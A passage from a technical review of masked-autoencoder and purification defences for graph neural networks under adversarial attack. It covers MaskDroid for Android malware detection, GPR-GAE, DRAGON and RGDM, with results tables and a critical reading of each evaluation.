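where the two weights are equal. The second term uses two learned vectors, $p_0$ for harmless apps and $p_1$ for malicious ones, which act as anchors. If $g$ is the representation of a malicious app, its loss is

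$$L_{\text{cl}} = \cos(g,p_0)^2 + \bigl(1-\cos(g,p_1)\bigr)^2$$

and for a harmless app the two anchors change places. An app with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the harmless anchor and 0.8 to the malicious one has a loss of $0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13$ if it is malicious and $0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13$ if it is harmless. In use, MaskDroid masks nothing and gives each app the class of the nearer anchor. Zheng and colleagues call this part contrastive, but it depends on labels, unlike the contrastive methods in the citation-graph experiments.

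#### Results under attack

The data consist of 114,210 apps from 2016 to 2020, of which 11,751 are malicious. Zheng and colleagues counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and as harmless if none did. They trained on 70% of the apps, used 20% to choose settings, and tested on the rest.

In the white-box attack, the attacker used the detector's gradients to find the most influential changes, but could make only additions that left the app working. For MaskDroid, this is close to the adaptive attack that the citation-graph experiments lack, because MaskDroid does not use its masks or decoder in classification and so has no separate defence to get around. The attack succeeded against MaskDroid 32.0% of the time, compared with 41.5% for the next best detector, and changed an average of 8.1% of the edges in MaskDroid's graphs.

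The black-box attacker trained a substitute model to imitate each detector's outputs, then attacked the substitute. The table gives these success rates and two measures of ordinary performance, all as percentages. Precision is the share of flagged apps that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious apps that the detector flags.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Black-box attack success |
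|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 76.3 | 71.2 | 100.0 |
| MalScan | 81.1 | 80.5 | 98.5 |
| MamaDroid | 92.2 | 76.8 | 69.0 |
| RAMDA | 82.1 | 80.0 | 19.2 |
| MsDroid | 58.2 | 61.5 | 13.2 |
| MaskDroid | 70.9 | 87.6 | 19.1 |

The attack had its lowest success rate here against MsDroid, a GNN detector that doesn't use masks and whose method of turning apps into graphs MaskDroid adopts. However, the attack changed 10.1% of edges on average against MaskDroid, compared with 0.5% against MsDroid. Zheng and colleagues count this as a practical advantage for MaskDroid, because each extra edge has to fit into a working app. The success rates also depend on how well each substitute model imitated its target, so a low rate may mean only that the attacker had a poor copy.

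MsDroid misses more malware even before any attack, which affects the comparison. If the attacks started only from apps that each detector had already caught, MsDroid would still catch about 53% of malicious apps under the black-box attack, RAMDA about 65% and MaskDroid about 71%. On the same assumption, MaskDroid would catch about 60% under the white-box attack.

#### More false alarms

MaskDroid has high recall, but it raises more false alarms than RAMDA. Among 10,000 apps with the same share of malware as the dataset, about 1,030 would be malicious. MaskDroid would catch 902 of them and raise 370 false alarms, while RAMDA would catch 824 and raise 180. MaskDroid's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 78.3%, below MamaDroid's 83.8% and RAMDA's 81.1%.

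The false alarms also make the results under attack harder to interpret. A detector that more readily labels apps malicious is harder to evade, even if its representations are no more stable, because the attacker has to change an app more before the detector labels it benign. A fairer comparison would set every detector to the same false-alarm rate before attacking it.

#### What reconstruction adds

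To separate the effects of the two losses, Zheng and colleagues trained versions of MaskDroid with one or both removed, using only apps from 2020. Versions without the anchors used an ordinary classifier instead.

| Version | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 91.8 | 73.0 | 81.3 |
| Masked reconstruction only | 88.6 | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| Anchors only | 89.6 | 72.0 | 79.9 |
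| Both (MaskDroid) | 77.2 | 88.3 | 82.4 |

Under the white-box attack, masked reconstruction and the anchors each lowered the success rate compared with the plain model, which has neither, and using both lowered it much further. The result for reconstruction alone is the best evidence in this experiment that masking itself helps. The model with only reconstruction flags slightly fewer apps as malicious than the plain model, so flagging more apps can't explain the improvement. However, it also detects malware less well, with an F1 score almost four points lower. If the attack started only from detected apps, some of the improvement could come from excluding the borderline malware this model misses, which is the easiest to disguise.

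The combined version's results are harder to interpret. Its recall is 15 points higher than that of the version with neither part, but it also raises about four times as many false alarms. Some of its resistance to attack probably comes from flagging more cases overall.

None of these versions reconstructs the graph without masks, so the experiment shows only the effect of the reconstruction task as a whole. An unmasked version might have had the same effect.

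The mask ratio made a large difference to robustness. On the 2020 apps, the attack succeeded 18.0% of the time with half of the nodes masked and 45.8% of the time with 80% masked, while the F1 score changed only from 82.4% to 80.4%. Half was the best of the four ratios that Zheng and colleagues attacked, which ran from 20% to 90%. This fits the prediction that a harder task favours robust features until too little context remains. It also shows that MaskDroid's advantage is fragile, since the 28-point gap between the two ratios is almost three times its lead over the next best detector in the main white-box test. That test included apps from all five years, and they used a ratio of 80% for it because that had worked best on the full dataset.

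#### How far the results carry

MaskDroid's main test mixed apps from all five years, so some training apps were newer than some test apps. When Zheng and colleagues trained on apps from 2016 to 2019 and tested on apps from 2020, MaskDroid's F1 score fell to 58.2%, still the highest of the six detectors but just ahead of Drebin's 57.3%. They did not repeat the attacks in this setting, although a deployed detector would also have to classify apps newer than its training data.

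*The Illusion of Success* (Tegegn and Rubin, 2026) raises doubts about what such detectors learn. The study retested six of them, including Drebin, MamaDroid and MalScan but not MaskDroid, on apps from 2011 to 2023. F1 scores on one collection ranged from 65.1% to 93.5% depending on the years, and every detector could beat the others on some measure in at least one period. A naive classifier that used only the apps' package names did about as well as the detectors, and sometimes better. MaskDroid's evaluation avoids some of the flaws that Tegegn and Rubin criticise, since it compared detectors on the same apps and with a realistic share of malware. But the argument for masking depends on the model learning to recognise malicious behaviour, and good detection scores don't prove that it has.

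Attacks have also improved. Zheng and colleagues used one established attack and left newer attacks and a comparison with adversarial training to future work. *FCGHunter* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a method for testing call-graph detectors that succeeded 87.9% of the time on average across 40 scenarios, at least 40.9% better than earlier attacks. MaskDroid's 32.0% is therefore best read as a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

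### SPMGAE: pruning before masking

ACGMAE and MaskDroid both leave the attacker's edges in the graph that the encoder processes. *SPMGAE* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead prunes the graph before masked training begins, separating out the edges that look like perturbations. The encoder then trains on the cleaner graph, with the suspicious part as extra training material, and the decoder reconstructs the graph in finer detail than usual. The pruning step can also be added to other masked graph autoencoders.

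According to the abstract of the SPMGAE paper, existing masked graph autoencoders have practically no defence when a graph is under attack or has low homophily. The GraphMAE results on PubMed agree with this, but on Cora and CiteSeer GraphMAE kept a clear lead over the GCN. The abstract reports that SPMGAE improves defensive performance by 10% to 25% on small datasets with heavy attacks. The developers added pruning because masking was not enough, so most of that gain presumably comes from the pruning.

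SPMGAE also aims to handle graphs with low homophily, where removing suspicious edges is harder because a rule that deletes edges between unlike nodes would destroy real information along with the attacker's additions. It is unclear how much of SPMGAE's gains would survive an adaptive attack until it is tested against one, as Jaccard-GCN was when its filter was defeated.

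## Can a reconstruction model repair an attacked graph before it is classified?

A reconstruction model can repair an attacked graph, at least when the graph is small. A model trained without labels to tell real edges from false ones can double a classifier's accuracy under a strong attack, even when the attacker knows about the repair. Such a model probably learns mostly from false edges that the training program adds on purpose, and the evidence that masking helps is weaker.

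Unlike ACGMAE and MaskDroid, a purifier removes or weakens the attacker's edges first, and an ordinary classifier then works on the repaired graph. Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, argue for this division of labour by splitting the loss of adversarial training in two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{unaffected}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{affected}}$$

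Here $\lambda$ is the share of nodes that the attack doesn't reach. In a two-layer GCN, an attack reaches a node if it alters an edge within two steps of it. A larger training budget lowers $\lambda$, so the classifier learns more from neighbourhoods that may no longer fit their labels. Developers therefore keep the budget low, which leaves the classifier exposed to stronger attacks. A purifier never predicts labels, so it can train on much more heavily damaged graphs.

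### Fixed rules for pruning

The simplest purifiers need no training. Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between nodes with too few features in common. For two papers with word sets $S_u$ and $S_v$, the similarity is

$$J(u,v) = \frac{|S_u \cap S_v|}{|S_u \cup S_v|}$$

If two papers each contain 20 distinct words and share five of them, their similarity is $5/35 \approx 0.14$. With only one shared word, it is $1/39 \approx 0.026$, still above the threshold of 0.01 that Lee and Park used to test this method. At that threshold, the filter removes few edges except those between papers with no words in common, so an attacker can get past it by linking papers that share one word.

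SVD-GCN relies on the observation that attacks mostly affect the weaker patterns in the adjacency matrix. It breaks the matrix into a sum of patterns, ordered by strength, and keeps only the strongest $r$:

$$A \approx \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The result is no longer mostly zeros, so storing it takes a lot of space. For ogbn-arxiv, it would have 28.7 billion entries and take up about 115 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Mujkanovic and colleagues defeated both rules with adaptive attacks.

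Jia, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *KCES*, criticise such rules as heuristics with no link to how well a GNN generalises. Their alternative, which also needs no training, groups the nodes into clusters and uses the clusters as stand-in labels $y$. It then computes

$$\text{complexity} = \frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1} y}{N}$$

where $H$ measures how similar the $N$ nodes are after message passing. A low value means that the labels fit the graph well. Each edge's score is the absolute change in complexity when the program removes that edge, and the program prunes the edges with the highest scores. But an absolute change has no direction, so an edge whose removal makes the labels fit worse can score as high as one whose removal makes them fit better.

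### Learning from injected edges

Lee and Park's purifier, GPR-GAE, is a graph autoencoder that learns from the graph what its real edges look like. Each training step damages a clean graph and asks the model to undo the damage:

1. Inject random false edges, one and a half times as many as there are real ones.
2. Mask 20% of the real edges and 20% of the injected ones by removing them from the input.
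3. Give every remaining edge a random weight, with the largest possible weight three times the smallest.
4. Score every real and injected edge, including the masked ones, and adjust the model to bring the scores of real edges closer to 1 and those of injected edges closer to 0.

A graph with 1,000 real edges gains 1,500 false ones in the first step. After masking, 800 real and 1,200 false edges remain in the model's input, so 60% of its edges are false. GPR-GAE's encoder passes messages along these false edges, unlike MaskGAE's, which makes its training much more like the conditions after an attack. The random edge weights prepare the model to take its own output as input, since a partly repaired graph has edges of many different strengths.

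### Neighbourhoods at several ranges

An ordinary GNN encoder makes linked nodes more alike, so a false edge helps to hide itself. GPR-GAE avoids this with eight filters that combine a node's surroundings in different ways:

$$H_k = \sum_{m=0}^{k} \gamma_{k,m}\, \tilde{A}^m H_0, \qquad k = 0, \dots, 7$$

$H_0$ is a simple transformation of the node features, and $\tilde{A}^m H_0$ gathers information from nodes $m$ steps away. $\tilde{A}$ is the adjacency matrix, rescaled for the number of neighbours and without the extra link from each node to itself. The coefficients $\gamma$ are learned and can be negative.

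Suppose a node and its three real neighbours all have the value $+1$, and an attacker links the node to another with the value $-1$. The average of its neighbours falls from 1 to 0.5. A filter that adds this average to the node's own value now gives 1.5 instead of 2, while one that subtracts it gives 0.5 instead of 0. The subtracting filter gives a nonzero output only when a node differs from its neighbours' average, which is a useful sign of a false edge. GPR-GAE concatenates the outputs of all eight filters, and a small network scores each edge from the combined representations of the two nodes it joins.

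The learned filters had varied mixtures of positive and negative coefficients on both Cora and Chameleon, a graph with low homophily. When Lee and Park replaced the filters with a two-layer GCN, the purifier did poorly, especially under attack.

### Repeating the repair

At test time, GPR-GAE repairs the graph in several rounds. If $A^{(t)}$ holds the edge weights after round $t$ and $f$ is the purifier, then

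$$A^{(t+1)} = A^{(t)} + \alpha\left(f(A^{(t)}) - A^{(t)}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the weight of an edge with weight 1 and score 0.2 drops to 0.6. Lee and Park set $\alpha = 1$, which replaces the weights with the scores, and stop after at most five rounds. The classifier receives the final weights unrounded. Judging by how much computation they say it needs, the purifier scores only edges already in the graph, so it can weaken an attacker's additions but probably can't restore deleted edges.

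They prove that the process settles down, provided that $f$ always brings two graphs closer together:

$$\lVert f(G_1) - f(G_2)\rVert \le L\,\lVert G_1 - G_2\rVert, \qquad L < 1$$

Each round then multiplies the distance to the final graph by at most $1-\alpha(1-L)$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $L = 0.4$, at most about 1% of the original distance remains after five rounds.

The theorem guarantees convergence, but not to the correct graph. Its assumption is also very strong. If it held across a region containing both the clean test graph and the attacked one, repeated repair would turn both into the same graph, and the attack would have no effect. Attacks still lower the purified classifiers' accuracy by many points, so the assumption probably fails for the changes an attacker picks. Lee and Park estimated $L$ from 100 pairs of graphs with randomly injected edges and found values between 0.28 and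 0.46 on six datasets. These are the largest values among the random pairs, but a deliberately chosen pair could give a larger one.

### When the attacker knows about the purifier

Lee and Park attacked the purifier and the classifier together, with full knowledge of both models, using PRBCD and its locally limited form, LRBCD. They tried eight loss functions and three block sizes to find the settings that hurt the purifier most. These were evasion attacks, and the test nodes were missing from the training graph, so the purifier couldn't succeed by memorising the clean edges.

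The table shows accuracy on Cora in percent. GPRGNN is an existing classifier with a single learned filter of the kind that GPR-GAE uses. Adversarial training used PRBCD with a budget of 0.2.

| Classifier and defence | Clean | PRBCD, 0.1 | PRBCD, 0.25 | PRBCD, 0.5 | LRBCD, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, none | 79.4 | 60.1 | 46.9 | 29.3 | 40.5 |
| GCN, adversarial training | 80.3 | 64.0 | 51.7 | 34.6 | 51.7 |
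| GCN, purification | 79.4 | 75.6 | 69.7 | 61.3 | 72.5 |
| GPRGNN, none | 81.4 | 63.0 | 49.4 | 33.1 | 44.2 |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 79.5 | 68.0 | 61.1 | 48.5 | 62.8 |
| GPRGNN, purification | 81.6 | 77.0 | 70.6 | 64.2 | 75.6 |

At the largest PRBCD budget, purification more than doubled the GCN's accuracy and beat the best adversarially trained model by almost 16 points. The attacks at that budget were two and a half times as large as those that model had trained on, but purification also led by nine points at the smallest budget. Clean accuracy hardly changed, and the largest loss across the eight classifiers that Lee and Park paired with the purifier was 0.9 points.

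The budget is a share of the edges around the test nodes, not of all the edges in the graph. Cora has about 271 test nodes with roughly four neighbours each, so a budget of 0.5 allows about 264 changes. That is only 5% of the graph's edges but nearly one change per test node.

Purification also beat adversarial training on CiteSeer, Cora-ML and PubMed, and on Chameleon, where low homophily rules out simply deleting edges between unlike nodes.

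This is the strongest evidence in favour of graph repair, though stronger attacks may exist. Each round of repair that shrinks the difference between two graphs also shrinks the gradients that PRBCD relies on, which may make the purifier look more robust than it is. An attack computed through a single round of repair, or one that does not use gradients, would help to test this.

### Transferred attacks and a larger graph

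On ogbn-arxiv, Lee and Park tested only transferred attacks, computed on an undefended GCN. The purifier can process the graph in batches, but an attacker's gradient takes too much memory to compute because it has to account for every edge at once. They suggest this memory requirement could count as an advantage of the defence. It would protect only against attackers who have limited hardware and can't find an approximation that needs less memory.

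The table shows accuracy in percent before and after a transferred PRBCD attack at a budget of 0.5. GOOD-AT trains 20 small networks to recognise edges added by an attack on a GCN, and deletes any edge that at least one of them flags.

| Defence | CiteSeer | PubMed | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GCN) | 71.5 → 25.3 | 75.1 → 24.1 | 70.8 → 33.1 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 69.8 → 40.6 | 74.3 → 36.0 | 67.6 → 35.0 |
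| SVD-GCN | 66.7 → 46.7 | 70.7 → 61.4 | out of memory |
| GOOD-AT | 68.1 → 56.6 | 73.0 → 68.9 | out of memory |
| GPR-GAE | 71.2 → 66.4 | 75.1 → 72.0 | 69.1 → 42.3 |

GPR-GAE improved on the undefended model by 48 points on PubMed but by only nine on ogbn-arxiv, where it also lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points. EvenNet, a GNN that ignores neighbours at odd distances, came close to GPR-GAE on ogbn-arxiv, with 39.0%. Ogbn-arxiv has 40 classes and lower homophily than PubMed, and GPR-GAE trained on 1% of its edges at a time, but no experiment shows which of these reduced the gain.

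SVD-GCN scored 61.4% on PubMed under transferred attacks but did worst of the seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked directly, which is a reason not to rely on transferred attacks. GPR-GAE's results on the small graphs are more convincing because they include adaptive attacks, but there are no adaptive-attack results to support its 42.3% on ogbn-arxiv.

### Injection or masking?

GPR-GAE's training adds many false edges to the graph and masks far fewer real ones. This suits the threat, since most attacks on graphs insert edges. It also makes GPR-GAE more like the denoising autoencoder of 2008 than MAE, although the 2008 model blanked out real information instead of adding false information.

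Lee and Park changed parts of the method one at a time on CiteSeer, using transferred attacks. Reducing the injected edges from 1.5 to 0.5 times the number of real edges made the purifier less effective. So did removing the random weights or limiting the filters to two steps. A single round of repair with a fixed cut-off gave higher accuracy on clean graphs than repeated repair, but lost much more accuracy under attack. No variant removed the masks while keeping the injected edges, so the contribution of masking is unknown. For ogbn-arxiv they raised the mask ratio to 50%, which suggests that the ratio matters when tuning the method.

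### DRAGON: masked paths and random noise

*Mitigating Emergent Robustness Degradation while Scaling Graph Learning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents DRAGON, a purifier that relies more directly on masking. Its denoiser trains on a clean graph in the same way as MaskGAE with path masking. It then scores how likely each edge of the attacked graph is and drops the low-scoring ones.

In their conference slides, Yuan and colleagues trace the idea to MAE, whose reconstructions look plausible even where they differ from the original image. Plausibility can help guide the repair of a graph, but an attacker can also choose false edges that look plausible.

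DRAGON's second part is a classifier that adds random noise to the node representations in every layer, which partly masks the influence of a malicious neighbour. The idea comes from differential privacy, which protects individual records in a dataset by adding enough noise that changing one record barely affects the probability of any result. Strong noise helps under heavy attack but lowers accuracy on clean graphs. Each layer therefore contains several sub-networks, called experts, with different noise levels, and a small gating network chooses among them.

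Yuan and colleagues derive a guarantee for this classifier. The prediction is stable if the expected score of the top class, $p_1$, exceeds that of the runner-up, $p_2$, by enough:

$$p_1 > e^{2\epsilon} p_2 + (1+e^{\epsilon})\,\delta$$

where smaller values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.01$ and a runner-up at 0.40, the top class needs a score of at least 0.51. The guarantee covers a limited change in a node's internal representation. They don't convert that limit into a number of injected nodes, so it certifies nothing about an actual attack.

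#### What the denoiser adds

The main experiments used node injection. The table shows accuracy in percent at the highest of five attack intensities. Flickr has 89,250 nodes and AMiner has 659,574.

| Version | Cora | CiteSeer | Flickr | AMiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 75.2 | 69.6 | 24.9 | 23.8 |
| Denoiser only | 76.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 | 28.1 |
| Noise only | 83.0 | 75.0 | 47.7 | 26.5 |
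| Both (DRAGON) | 83.3 | 75.3 | 48.8 | 39.7 |

On the first three graphs, noise accounts for most of the improvement, and adding the denoiser gains about one point or less. On AMiner, noise and the denoiser work much better together than either alone. Another table in the paper lists DRAGON at 49.7% on AMiner, but 39.7% fits better with its 42.5% under the next weaker attack.

The base model also explains much of the robustness on the two small graphs, Cora and CiteSeer. For these, Yuan and colleagues built DRAGON on GATGuard, which is itself a defence. Without DRAGON, GATGuard scored 79.4% on Cora under this attack, compared with 14.3% for a plain GAT.

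The denoiser leaves most of the false edges in place. At the highest intensity on Cora, the attacker adds 675 nodes with up to 20 edges each, or up to 13,500 false edges in a graph with 5,148 real ones. The denoiser removes 25.1% of the false edges and 7.4% of the real ones, which could leave about 10,100 false edges and 4,800 real ones. At the lowest intensity it removes 36.2% of the false edges, so it becomes less effective as the attack grows. Even on a clean graph, it deletes 4.6% of the edges.

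There is some evidence that masking helps. Yuan and colleagues also tried an ordinary graph autoencoder as the denoiser on Cora, and report that the masked version reduced clean accuracy slightly more but improved accuracy under attack by more. The denoiser contributes little on Cora, so the effect of masking on the whole system must be modest.

#### Attacks that ignore the repair

The attacker in these experiments used a GCN to compute the injected nodes and knew nothing about the denoiser or the noise. Yuan and colleagues explain that the repair step has no usable gradient, which makes adaptive attacks hard to compute. Jaccard-GCN's filter has no gradient either, but an adaptive attack still succeeded against it.

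DRAGON scored about 80% on Cora under two attacks that its developers call adaptive. One left a plain model at 75.3% and SVD-GCN at 20.1%, which suggests it exploited SVD-GCN's weakness rather than DRAGON's. An adaptive attack on DRAGON would inject edges that the denoiser scores highly and average gradients over the random noise.

DRAGON trains quickly, taking 23 seconds on Cora compared with 4 for a GAT and 328 for SVD-GCN. But on AMiner, an adversarially trained GAT reached 61.1% under the strongest attack, far above either figure for DRAGON. Combining DRAGON with adversarial training gave 62.0%, so the repair and the noise together added less than one percentage point to adversarial training alone.

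### When the training graph is already poisoned

GPR-GAE and DRAGON both learn from a clean graph. If an attacker has poisoned the training graph, the false edges are among those that the purifier learns to keep. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RGDM*, address this case with a Robust Graph Diffusion Model, which for the most part adds to the graph instead of repairing it:

1. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct the attacked graph's features and edges. A learned mask excludes edges that seem unreliable, and a penalty favours representations with few independent directions.
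2. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into new representations of a chosen class.
3. The decoder converts these into synthetic nodes, each with a label and with edges to existing nodes.
4. An ordinary or robust GNN trains on the attacked graph together with the synthetic nodes.

The mask here is a learned filter, unlike the random masks of masked autoencoding, and it affects only the generator. The classifier still trains on a graph that contains the attacker's edges.

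After Metattack had changed 25% of Cora's edges, the synthetic nodes raised the accuracy of a GCN from 47.5% to 61.4%, and that of SG-GSR, a GNN designed to resist attacks, from 77.8% to 79.1%. Part of the benefit is unrelated to attacks, because the extra labelled nodes also improved the GCN's accuracy by 1.7 points on the clean graph. Filtering also helped, since the GCN's accuracy under attack fell from 61.4% to 56.7% when Wang and colleagues removed the loss term that uses the mask.

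They also tested a version that repairs the graph by adding noise to each node and its edges and then reconstructing them. On the same attacked graph, Pro-GNN's accuracy was 69.7% on its own, 71.0% with repair, 72.3% with synthetic nodes and 72.9% with both. Repair added 1.3 points alone and 0.6 points on top of the synthetic nodes.

Repair can even do harm when the classifier is already robust. Wang and colleagues used two diffusion-based purifiers, GDDM and DiffSP, to clean the graph before SG-GSR. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced DiffSP in *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification*. The figures are accuracies in percent under Metattack at 25%.

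| Input to SG-GSR | Cora | CiteSeer | PolBlogs | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked graph | 77.8 | 72.7 | 87.8 | 87.2 |
| Repaired by GDDM | 77.2 | 71.6 | 84.8 | 85.9 |
| Repaired by DiffSP | 76.8 | 71.8 | 85.6 | 86.8 |
| Attacked graph with synthetic nodes | 79.1 | 75.3 | 88.8 | 88.6 |

Both purifiers made SG-GSR less accurate on all four datasets than it was on the unrepaired graphs. The test may be unfair to DiffSP, which was designed for evasion attacks, because Metattack poisons the training data.

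The diffusion model is slow to train. It took about an hour on Cora and five hours on PubMed using one high-end processor, whereas DRAGON took 23 seconds on a slightly larger version of Cora. On ogbn-arxiv, training the autoencoder alone took seven and a half hours. The synthetic nodes improved a GCN's accuracy on that dataset by 1.2 points when an attack had changed 20% of the edges.

Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the defence and could alter the final graph, including the edges of synthetic nodes, with the same number of changes as before. On Cora, SG-GSR scored 77.8% with synthetic nodes and 74.8% without them. When the attack also used gradients from the learned mask, the scores fell to 76.9% and 74.5%. However, the attacker changed the graph only after the program had generated the synthetic nodes, so the generator had apparently learned from a clean graph. A harder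 test would poison the original graph with changes chosen to make the generator produce misleading nodes.
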